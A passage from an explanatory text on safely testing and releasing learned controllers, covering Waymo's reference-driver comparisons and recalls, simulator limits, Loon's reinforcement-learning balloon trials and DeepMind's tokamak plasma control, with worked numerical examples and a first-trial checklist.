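| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions is too small to show that the software avoids more crashes in general. Kusano and colleagues cited the 84% figure in 2022, so the results are also older than the publication date suggests, and the software on the road today is different.

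The reconstructions relied on police reports, which leave room for error. If a speeding car was really going 5 km/h faster than in the reconstruction, an avoided crash might become a collision. Running each case at a range of plausible speeds would show how much the result depends on details like this. A set of human crashes also contains only mistakes that humans make, so it can't reveal errors peculiar to a robotaxi.

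### Modelling the moments before an emergency

NIEON starts with the tested car's speed and position at the beginning of an emergency, so it can't show that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier. For example, the Cruise robotaxi sped up while a pedestrian was still crossing its lane. A comparison that began when she landed in front of the car would not have counted that acceleration against it.

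In June 2026 Waymo introduced a broader model called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. ReD simulates how a driver updates their beliefs about what others will do, deals with uncertainty and chooses between braking and swerving. It can also anticipate a risk and avoid the emergency. According to Waymo's *Introducing Waymo's New Reference Model for Human Collision Avoidance* (2026), the model runs without human annotation and could assess thousands of scenarios. The announcement doesn't include Waymo's software's results against ReD. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can test whether ReD behaves like a careful driver.

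### When a search finds nothing

The ACAS X search found no near collision from 82 of its 100 two-aircraft starting positions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is inconclusive, because a near collision may have been impossible from those positions or the search may have missed one.

When no failure is found, random testing allows a firmer conclusion than guided search. If 3 million random runs produce no failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure in any one run is below about one in a million, provided the runs represent real conditions. A guided search of the same length doesn't support this calculation, because its runs aren't a random sample and may all have explored variations of the same few situations.

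One way to judge a search is to plant known faults in the software and count how many it finds. If it finds 19 of 20, its failure to find any in the original software is more reassuring than if it finds five. But faults that nobody has thought of may be harder to find than the planted ones.

### Where simulators go wrong

A search can't find a failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce. In the braking example, the car stopped on a wet road with 5 m to spare. If the real tyres allowed a deceleration of only 3 m/s² instead of the simulated 4, the score would be −1 m. An engineer who replays a failure on a test track will find out whether the simulator was too pessimistic. Errors that make a scenario look too safe are more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to investigate a pass.

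Waymo therefore repeated about 70 simulated scenarios on a test track before each launch of driverless service, using the same software. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car had to be level with or ahead of the real one. These conditions make the simulator more likely to overstate danger than understate it. But the track tests used soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, since a robotaxi can't safely hit a real car. The ACAS Xa developers similarly flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to validate their simulations, but such flights are restricted to encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart.

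Simulators that generate scenes with AI can also produce too few crashes, because they learn mostly from uneventful driving. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests this in world models, which are networks that generate possible continuations of a scene. When started half a second before a real crash, two existing models generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of their continuations. A third model, designed to correct the bias, generated one in 86%. It also generated a collision in 8% of continuations of similar footage without a crash, compared with 2% for the other two.

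These percentages show that a model can generate convincing traffic and still leave out most crashes. A planner tested in that traffic would look much safer than it is. The percentages don't apply to Waymo's simulator, which is a different system.

Rare scenes are also one of the main reasons for using generated worlds. Waymo's *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that can produce camera and lidar data for a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. The simulator can show whether the software responds sensibly to an elephant, but it is much harder to check whether the generated lidar data matches what the car would record from a real one.

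### One model as driver, simulator and critic

Waymo adapts one foundation model separately for its driver, its simulator and the Critic, a program that looks for bad driving. This lets improvements in one benefit the others, but all three may also get the same situations wrong.

If the foundation model was trained on very few examples of people lying on the road, the simulator may rarely generate such a person, the driver may not recognise one, and the Critic may not flag the car's failure to slow down. All three would then fail together, just as the networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake.

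Waymo presents the Critic as the answer to the risk of the driver "grading its own homework". The Critic examines millions of miles of real driving each week and can draw on tens of billions of simulated miles, while engineers concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo also points to the separate onboard layer that checks trajectories, and says that no amount of simulation can replace experience on real roads.

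The appeal to real roads is the strongest of these replies, because a real person can lie on the road whether or not the foundation model has learned to represent one. But driving on real roads only helps if someone notices the failures, and a Critic with the same blind spot might miss them. Some evidence doesn't depend on the model, such as impacts recorded by an accelerometer and incidents reported by police officers, passengers and remote staff. An assessor could collect incidents found in these ways, then check how many the Critic had flagged and how many the simulator can reproduce.

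## Running first trials on real hardware with Loon balloons and the TCV tokamak

Even with a good simulator, a policy's first trial on real equipment may expose errors that no search found. How safe the trial is depends on what the policy could damage and how quickly something else could take over. Loon, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, let a policy steer balloons over the Pacific for 39 days. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center let another policy control the plasma in a fusion device called TCV for about a second at a time.

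### Steering by going up and down

Loon's balloons carried mobile-phone base stations about 20 km above the ground to serve places with poor coverage. They drifted with the wind, so Loon could steer them only by moving them up or down to a layer where the wind blew in a useful direction.

The documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator of this task, describes how the balloon changes altitude. One compartment holds a lifting gas such as helium, and another holds air. Pumping in more air makes the balloon heavier, so it sinks, and releasing air makes it rise. The pump uses a lot of power, while releasing air uses almost none. Solar panels charge the battery only by day, so at night the balloon can always climb but has to limit its descents.

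The winds are also uncertain. Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues (2021), in *Loon Library*, put the average error of their main forecast at about 4.5 metres a second for current winds and 7 metres a second for winds ten days ahead. An error of 4.5 metres a second that lasted three hours would carry a balloon almost 49 km from its predicted position. In both of Loon's trials, the balloons had to stay within 50 km of a fixed point.

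### The old controller and its replacement

Loon's engineers had spent years refining a hand-written controller called StationSeeker. It belonged to a family of controllers that gave every reachable altitude a score, roughly

V = k(1 − C) + CG

where G is how useful the wind there appears to be, C is the confidence in that estimate, from 0 to 1, and k sets the value of exploring. Suppose k is 0.5. A well-measured altitude with C = 0.9 and G = 0.6 scores 0.59. A little-known one with C = 0.1 and G = 0.8 scores 0.53, so the balloon stays with the wind it has measured. If that wind became less useful and G fell to 0.4, its score would drop to 0.41 and the balloon would go exploring.

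This rule looks at one move at a time. Candido (2020), Loon's technical chief, estimates in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that there are about 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, which makes searching through them impractical. According to Candido, Loon and Google instead trained a neural network to estimate the value of each action, using tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. The simulator used historical winds, and Loon's software could add artificial noise to them. Without such noise, a policy might learn to rely on forecasts more accurate than any it would receive in flight.

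### From one balloon to a controlled comparison

In July 2019 Loon flew two balloons near each other over Peru at the same time, one under a learned controller and the other under StationSeeker, so neither controller had much advantage from the weather. The learned controller kept its balloon consistently closer to the target, and nobody had to intervene in either flight. But this was only one pair of balloons, and Candido acknowledges that a single result can be luck.

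The second trial took place over the equatorial Pacific, where StationSeeker was known to work very well. Over 39 days, a newer learned controller steered balloons for almost 3,000 flight hours, an average of about three balloons at a time. AI Business reports that it kept them near their station 55.1% of the time, 3.5 hours a day more than StationSeeker, which therefore managed about 40%. The learned controller also used less power, because it didn't rush towards the target, overshoot and turn back.

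The result may not hold elsewhere, since *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites simulations in which success varied greatly with season and region. Time in range is also a measure of phone service quality rather than safety. Even the better controller left its balloons out of range 45% of the time, so Loon had to be able to cope with out-of-range balloons.

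### What could override the balloon's policy

If the network had failed by repeatedly ordering a balloon to descend, the pump would have drained the battery, raised the pressure inside the envelope and brought the balloon closer to air traffic. The Balloon Learning Environment treats an empty battery, a low altitude, and too much or too little pressure as critical failures. Its simulated balloons have a safety layer against each, but according to the documentation, extreme conditions can still defeat these layers.

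Alexander and colleagues describe the protections on the real fleet.

| Hazard | Protection |
|---|---|
| Battery runs out | A minimum charge, below which the balloon may not spend power on steering or phone service |
| Pressure gets too high | Onboard software that prevents over-pressurisation |
| Balloon suddenly loses height | Onboard software that reacts at once, with software on the ground as a backup |
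| Contact is lost | The balloon holds its last ordered altitude, then starts to descend after a set time, such as three hours |
| Balloon drifts towards a no-fly zone | A separate steering controller that takes over temporarily |
| Storm forms below | A minimum safe altitude, to which the balloon climbs |

The minimum charge falls through the night. If the essential equipment uses P watts and the solar panels will start working again in t hours, the battery must hold at least Pt watt-hours. With an essential load of 100 watts, this is 1,000 watt-hours ten hours before the panels restart and 500 five hours before. A descent that uses 100 watt-hours would therefore leave too little charge if the battery held 1,050 at the ten-hour point, but enough if it held 650 at the five-hour point. The essential equipment includes the satellite link and the device that ends the flight, so nobody could control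 a balloon with a flat battery.

The no-fly protection resembles a latched Simplex switch. One program estimated each balloon's risk of entering a forbidden area. If the risk was too high, a dedicated controller steered the balloon away until the risk fell below 10%. Loon could not guarantee that this would work because the wind forecasts were poor, so the switch was an engineering override.

The steering software ran in data centres, and sending a command by satellite and receiving a reply took one to three minutes. The protections that had to act quickly, or without a connection, ran on the balloon. Loon's policy was never to update that onboard software after launch, so engineers could replace the learned controller without changing the protections.

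These details describe the whole fleet in 2021. Candido says a safety layer surrounded the learned network but doesn't list what it checked, so the protections in the Pacific trial may have differed somewhat.

Flight engineers supervised the fleet around the clock, but none of them watched a particular balloon. Software looked for problems such as low power or a risky flight path and alerted the engineer on duty, who could assign a different steering controller. If the learned controller had misbehaved, an engineer could have switched the balloon to StationSeeker, which already had a long record. A wind of 10 metres a second carries a balloon from the centre of a circle of 50 km radius to its edge in about 1.4 hours. Getting it back can take days or weeks, but the main loss would have been time.

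### Few people below

If all these protections had failed, the harm would have depended on where the balloon came down. Suppose falling equipment endangers anyone within an area of 100 square metres. That area would contain an average of 0.1 people in a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, but only one ten-millionth of a person in an ocean with one person per 1,000 square kilometres. Moving the trial from the town to the ocean therefore reduces the expected harm from each fall by a factor of a million without changing the policy.

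The trial was far too short to establish such a low risk by itself. Alexander and colleagues cite a crewed-aviation target of 1.5 fatal accidents per 100 million flight hours, though they consider risk per flight hour a poor measure for uncrewed balloons. With 95% confidence, 3,000 hours without a serious failure would rule out only failure rates above one per 1,000 hours. Even the 1.9 million hours that Loon's whole fleet flew would be about a hundred times too few to confirm the aviation target.

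Loon also limited what it could lose. According to Loon's *312 Days in the Stratosphere*, one of the balloons had provided three months of test service in Peru before it went to the Pacific. After the trial, Loon used learned steering in its normal operations. The company closed in 2021 because it could not make the business profitable.

### Holding a plasma with 19 coils

In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device, magnetic fields hold a very hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma away from the walls. TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, has a vessel 1.5 m high and about half a metre wide. Its 19 control coils can produce plasmas of many shapes. Tall, narrow plasmas retain heat better, but they are unstable because if one moves slightly up or down, the magnetic forces push it further in that direction.

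For small movements, the displacement grows as

z(t) = z₀e^(λt)

where λ is the growth rate. The most elongated plasma in the trial had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second. Without control, a displacement of 1 mm would double every half a millisecond and reach 10 cm in 3.3 milliseconds. A two-legged robot, by comparison, takes about a second to fall.

Engineers usually calculate a tokamak's coil currents in advance, then add separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. Each new shape takes considerable work. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced this arrangement with a single neural network. It read 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltage of every coil 10,000 times a second.

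Signal processing took half of each cycle, which left 50 microseconds for the network. The team kept the network small, compiled it into code guaranteed to finish in that time, and tested the timing of every version before using it. The guarantee did not cover whether the network's commands were good.

### Limits that apply only in training

The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies running in parallel. Properties that cannot be measured directly during an experiment, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, varied from run to run within ranges taken from earlier TCV experiments. The team also simulated sensor noise and delays. It did no further training on the real device.

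The reward combined scores between 0 and 1 for goals such as the plasma's position, current and shape. The team often used methods that give extra weight to the worst score, such as the geometric mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so the policy gains little from a perfect current if the plasma is in the wrong place.

A simulation ended early, with a large penalty, if a coil current exceeded its limit or the plasma came too close to a known instability. Degrave and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to keep the policy away from conditions the simulator modelled badly. This makes a policy less likely to exploit errors in the simulator, provided engineers know where those errors are.

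One penalty dealt with a fault in the real equipment. A coil's power supply could get stuck at zero if the requested voltage was too low when the current changed direction. After seeing this fault, the team penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to use more voltage when reversing a current.

Luo and colleagues' cooling controller discarded forbidden commands while it ran. The TCV controller learned its limits during training, so it tended to respect them but could still break them in situations training had not covered.

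### Handover and the first shapes

TCV's conventional controller formed the plasma and held it steady, then handed over to the policy at a fixed time, 87.2 milliseconds into the first test. Every training run in the simulator had begun from a handover state that the team reconstructed from an earlier TCV experiment, so the policy took control in conditions that had occurred many times in training.

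In that first test, the policy raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and changed its shape. It then returned the plasma to its condition at handover and reduced the current to 70 kiloamperes for a safe shutdown. The team had aimed to keep the shape within 2 cm and the current within 5 kiloamperes of their targets. Typical errors were well below these margins in this test and in most of the harder ones.

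| Plasma | Shape error | Current error |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 0.75 cm | 0.62 kA |
| Highly elongated | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
| Shape proposed for the large ITER tokamak, with extra heating | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
| Cross-section like a reversed D | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

Before testing the policy on a heated plasma, the team ran it without heating. It performed similarly in both runs until the heating came on. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds planned.

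These results show that policies trained only in simulation can control a real plasma accurately. The paper describes successful experiments but doesn't report how many attempts failed or ended early, so readers can't work out how often a policy fails.

### If the policy had lost the plasma

A plasma that escapes control hits the wall, cools and goes out. This sudden loss of the plasma and its current, called a disruption, puts heat and mechanical force on the machine. Degrave and colleagues warn that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. They recommend an interlock or a simpler fallback controller for any tokamak that can't tolerate certain kinds of disruption. The argument that the TCV trial was safe was mainly that the machine could survive a failed experiment. The runs were also short, so a bad policy had little time to do harm, and engineers could study the data before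 trying again.

Loon's safety argument depended more on in-flight protections, because a balloon had to survive for weeks and could drift over other countries. Neither team had a formal safety guarantee for its policy, and one would have added little. Loon's balloons would still have needed a battery reserve and a way to end the flight. At TCV, a proof would have had to assume that the simulator modeled the plasma accurately, which was one of the things the experiment was meant to test.

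Handing a plasma back to the conventional controller would have been much harder than reassigning a balloon. Suppose the conventional controller could recover a plasma up to 2 cm out of place, and a monitor raised the alarm at 1 cm. At a growth rate of 1,400 per second, the handover would have to take effect within half a millisecond, or five control cycles. At 150 per second, the rate in the first test, it could take almost 5 milliseconds. The conventional controller would also need settings for the plasma's shape at that moment, and preparing those for every new shape would bring back much of the work the learned policy was meant to avoid.

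### Larger tokamaks

Larger tokamaks don't tolerate failure as well as TCV does. ITER is designed for a plasma current of 15 million amperes, a hundred times the current in the first TCV test. The magnetic energy that a disruption must release grows with the square of the current, so it would be 10,000 times greater in ITER, even before accounting for ITER's larger size.

Cutting power to the coils would not make such a machine safe, because it would leave the plasma uncontrolled. A tokamak, like a two-legged robot, needs working control to stop gently. In the first TCV test, the learned policy reduced the current before shutdown. A larger machine would need an independent controller that could do this after the policy had failed, from any state the policy might leave the plasma in.

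Degrave and colleagues are confident that their method would work on other tokamaks with a few basic changes, because the same equations describe the magnetic behaviour of all present-day machines. But they say they can't predict how well it would perform. The method needs an existing controller to start the plasma, and past experiments to supply the training ranges and handover states. A new tokamak has no past experiments, so its operators would have to run it with a conventional controller first.

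Operators could then try the learned policy at low current. At a third of the full current, the magnetic energy is only a ninth as large, so the tokamak would be more likely to survive if the policy failed. But success at low current is weaker evidence that the policy would work at full current, where the plasma may behave differently.

Engineers can also give the learning program a smaller role. Degrave and colleagues mention earlier work on KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak, in which Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to develop feedforward signals for controlling the plasma's pressure. These signals are planned inputs that don't depend on live measurements, so engineers can inspect the whole sequence before an experiment. A feedback policy chooses its commands during the experiment, so engineers can check beforehand only how it behaves in simulated examples. However, a fixed sequence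 can't respond if the plasma does something unexpected.

### Checklist for a first trial

- Choose a place and a machine where the worst plausible failure costs time or replaceable equipment, and count the people below or nearby as well as the staff.
- Work out how long it takes for a detectable error to become irreversible. Credit a safeguard, including a person, only if it can act within that time.
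- Keep the limits that protect the equipment in software or hardware that the trial doesn't change.
- Hand over from a state that the existing controller reaches routinely and that the policy has met often in training.
- Test the fallback from the states in which the new policy could leave the system, including unusual ones.
- Agree beforehand on who can end the trial and what will make them do so.
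- Run the old controller under the same conditions, and change one thing at a time.
- Report every run, including those that failed or ended early.

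## Releasing in stages with shadow mode and operating limits

Loon could test its policy over an almost empty ocean, but a robotaxi shares the street with the public from its first driverless trip. Its developer can limit the possible harm by restricting where and when the cars drive and by releasing software in stages, each exposing more people than the last. Other learned controllers have also been introduced in stages. At ENEOS, for example, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations for six months before it took control of the valves.

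### Six stages and their stopping rules

A stage is worth the delay if it produces evidence that earlier stages couldn't and someone has decided in advance which results would stop the release. Without that rule, a team under pressure to launch can explain away each bad result.

| Stage | New evidence | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay: the software processes recorded sensor data | How its output differs from the old version's | It misses something important that the old version detected |
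| Shadow mode: it runs on live data without acting | How it handles current traffic, and whether it runs on time on the real computer | Late outputs, or disagreements that nobody can explain |
| Supervised use: it acts, and a person can take over | What follows from its commands | People prevent harm more often than the agreed limit, or can't react in time |
| Small unsupervised area: it acts alone | How fallbacks and remote support work with no driver | A serious failure, or more minor ones than predicted |
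| Expansion: more cars, places and conditions | Rare events and local differences | A new kind of failure, or too little evidence from the last stage |
| Withdrawal: the operator restricts or stops the service | How quickly the restriction takes effect, and later whether the repair works | For the return to service: an unknown cause or an untested repair |

Offline replay requires few resources, and engineers can run both versions on identical recordings. But recorded traffic can't react to the controller's actions, so replay tests perception and prediction better than driving decisions.

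Supervised use is the first stage in which the software's commands take effect. It can make the software look better than it is, because when a safety driver takes over early, nobody sees what the software would have done. Safety drivers also do things that a count of takeovers leaves out, such as talking to a police officer at a roadblock. Some of the problems this hides appear only after the driver has gone, which is a good reason to keep the first unsupervised area small.

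Injuries in a small area are too rare to base a stopping rule on, so the rule has to use more common events, such as hard braking or cars blocking the road.

### What shadow mode records

Tesla sells cars that people drive themselves, so it can run unreleased software in the background on a huge number of journeys. When the company announced new self-driving hardware in October 2016, Elon Musk said shadow mode would show when the computer would have prevented an accident and when it would have caused one.

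Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described one use of shadow mode to investors in April 2019. Tesla ran a neural network in customers' cars to predict when a car in the next lane was about to cut in, without letting the predictions affect the driving. It collected the cases in which the network predicted a cut-in that never came or missed one that did. Engineers then used those cases to retrain the network.

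Shadow mode works well for testing predictions about whether another car will cut in. A silent prediction can't influence the other car, so the log shows within a second or two whether the prediction was right. But the log can't show what would have happened after a driving decision that nobody carried out.

Suppose a person drives towards a junction at 15 m/s, and the silent policy would have started braking at 2 m/s² three seconds before the person did. After those three seconds, the policy's car would have been 9 m further back and moving at 9 m/s. The log records the disagreement, but every later image comes from a car that didn't brake early, so the log can't show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time or what the policy would have done next.

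Even the number of disagreements can be misleading. Because the real car doesn't slow down when the policy calls for braking, the policy may call for it again at every step. At ten decisions a second, a single three-second difference in when to brake is logged as 30 disagreements.

A lack of disagreement is also weak evidence. If the driver and the policy both overlook a cyclist, the log records no disagreement. A competent driver also keeps the car out of situations that a bad policy would get into. If a policy has a slight tendency to drift towards the kerb, the car never reaches the kerb in shadow mode, so nobody learns whether the policy could recover. Musk's tally of crashes prevented and caused therefore can't come from the log alone, because someone has to estimate what would have happened if the policy had been driving.

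### Judging a disagreement

Engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the policy drive on from the moment of disagreement. The result depends on how the simulated people behave. Suppose the policy's car and another car 20 m behind it are both travelling at 15 metres a second and can brake equally well. If the policy brakes hard, the car behind covers 15 m for each second its driver takes to respond. It stops with 5 m to spare if the driver takes one second, but hits the policy's car if the driver takes two. A single simulation would show only one of these outcomes, so engineers should try a realistic range of response times and report how many runs end in a collision.

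Human reviewers can judge things that a simulator models badly, such as whether braking would have confused other drivers. But reviewers who know that the recorded trip ended safely may favour what the driver did. Stopping the video at the point where the driver and the controller disagreed, and hiding which choice was the driver's, reduces this bias.

Review is also slow. If 10,000 cars each log one disagreement an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, every hour the fleet drives creates about 333 hours of review. Software therefore has to choose which cases people review. Reviewers should also get some random cases, or they will never find out what the software misses.

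Both methods assess an event that didn't happen. To observe the policy's actual effects, engineers have to let it act, with a person ready to take over.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a robotaxi company decides whether software is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, in five groups, that the company reviews before a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the review applies to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

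| Group | Criteria | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and requirements | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether engineers have identified possible causes of harm, set requirements and checked that the system meets them |
| Collisions | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; high-severity assessment | Performance against a reference driver and human crash rates, and in scenarios that could cause serious injuries |
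| Conduct on the road | Impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users | Improper stops and stranded cars, traffic violations, and behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and others |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management | Whether staff have dealt with bugs, judged by the worst plausible harm, and resolved larger risks on time |
| Cars in service | Field safety | Whether staff monitor the fleet and can suspend the service |

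The six criteria on collisions and conduct rely mainly on predictions of how the new release will drive, which are based partly on observations. The predicted collision rate, for instance, combines real collisions with simulations of how other recorded events could have ended. But any data from public service come from earlier releases, so they can mislead if the new release changes the behaviour being predicted.

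Most of the remaining criteria concern whether staff have done specified work properly. Only field safety is mainly about observing cars in service, and before a launch the Board can judge only whether the monitoring is set up properly. It becomes clear whether the predictions were right once the cars are on the road.

The owner of each method behind the criteria reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders then drafts a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. Different staff write and review the safety case, but everyone in this process works for Waymo.

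Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. The Board combines the criteria qualitatively, and no criterion has formal priority over the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. An outsider can therefore see which subjects Waymo reviews, but not how good the results have to be.

### Limits on where, when and how far

The Board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog from the operational design domain (ODD), update the fleet gradually, cap the total mileage and choose how to divide that mileage among cities.

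A mileage cap limits how much harm an undiscovered fault can do. Suppose the Board can't rule out a rate as high as one serious failure per million miles. A cap of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious failures at or below 0.1. The cap means fewer pedestrians encounter the cars, but it doesn't reduce the risk to those who do.

Releasing an update gradually helps only if the first cars to get it encounter the relevant situations often enough to reveal faults. Suppose a fault appears once in 2,000 encounters with stopped school buses, and the whole fleet has 4,000 such encounters a week. If every car had the new software, there would be about two incidents a week. If only 5% of the cars had it, they would have 200 encounters and an expected 0.1 incidents a week, with a 90% chance of none in a given week. Each stage should therefore last until the cars have had enough of the relevant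 encounters.

Waymo narrowed its ODD in response to flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high flood risk, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The company later recalled 3,791 vehicles, with this restriction as the interim remedy while engineers worked on a permanent one.

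The restriction worked within hours because it didn't depend on making the cars better at handling water, and because staff could apply it from a forecast and a map. A limit such as "avoid closed lanes" is much harder to enforce, since a road crew may put out cones at short notice and the car then has to recognise them. An operator who doubts that the car can do this has to exclude the whole freeway. That may put more cars on ordinary streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, so a new limit needs its own risk assessment.

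### Recall over stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and move it to clear the road.

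The old feature had caused no such behaviour until the new prediction method triggered it. Earlier releases didn't combine the two, so records of how those releases behaved around school buses would have looked reassuring. Replaying long waits behind school buses offline with both the old and new versions might have exposed the change.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release widely |
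| 22 September | Field monitoring picks up an event that Waymo later identifies as the first known case |
| 25 September | A Waymo car receives the first of 12 citations linked to the fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent update |
| 5–17 November | The update reaches the fleet in steps |
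| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The filing reports no collisions. It also shows that releasing updates gradually delays fixes as well as new faults. Some cars got the update up to 12 days later than others, and the last citation linked to the fault came during that period, on 14 November.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating at certain times. Before the recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. The recall filing describes a software update but no interim restriction on operating near schools.

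Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint from the district that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The complaint concerned a car that had driven on while a student was still in the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining an incident that happened on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the last car received the update.

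In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, dates the query to 6 November and says Waymo reports no citations since March.

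Those later incidents show that the repair didn't end the problem, or that the problem had another cause as well. The repair could still have lowered the rate of incidents, even if most came after it, because the period after it was much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 25 in the ten months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. The best measure would be incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the repair.

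### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times the following April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

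On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Either the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or it had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

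Unlike the school bus filing, this one doesn't attribute the fault to a particular release. Comparing a new version with the old one can reveal regressions but misses weaknesses that both share. The freeway problem came to light after Waymo had expanded into a new setting.

The entries resumed in the autumn. Eight cars drove in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three more cars entered a coned-off area on 9 November. A day later, another drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock (Rivers, 2026).

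California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order came on 11 November and covers both Waymo's service and its driverless tests. Waymo also stopped freeway driving outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

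On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still developing a remedy. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

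### Did the controls work?

Waymo's defenders can point out that the company found many of these events itself, identified causes and narrowed the operating domain when it needed to. It restricted operations on the day of the flood incident and within a day of the April and May freeway clusters. It reported no collisions or injuries from the school bus fault or the autumn lane entries. On this view, some undiscovered faults are inevitable, and staged release is meant to find them before anyone gets hurt.

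The lack of injuries is weak evidence that the lane entries were safe. If the eleven autumn entries were independent, they would rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per entry, with 95% confidence. A far lower risk would still be dangerous in a construction zone with workers on foot. Waymo's overall crash rate doesn't show whether the entries were safe either, because a few lane entries barely affect it.

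Waymo's monitoring evidently picked up some sign of both the school bus and closed-lane problems, although critics can reply that the public found them first. Media reports prompted the federal investigation, a school district counted the violations, and a state regulator ended freeway driving in California. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a widely shared video of the attempt to pass the police roadblock. By Waymo's own account, its first monitored school bus event came three days before the first citation, though the company didn't recognise the event's significance until later. Waymo also says it had already responded to closed-lane entries with an update before the DMV acted.

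The records support a different criticism, that Waymo relied too readily on its repairs. It lifted the April restriction after improving how its cars responded to closures, and seven cars entered construction zones in May. It returned to freeways in June with new software, and cars drove into closed lanes in October. In early November it issued another update while freeway service continued, and three cars entered a closed area three days later. The operating limits worked while they were in force, but Waymo decided to lift them, or not to impose them, based on predictions that turned out to be wrong.

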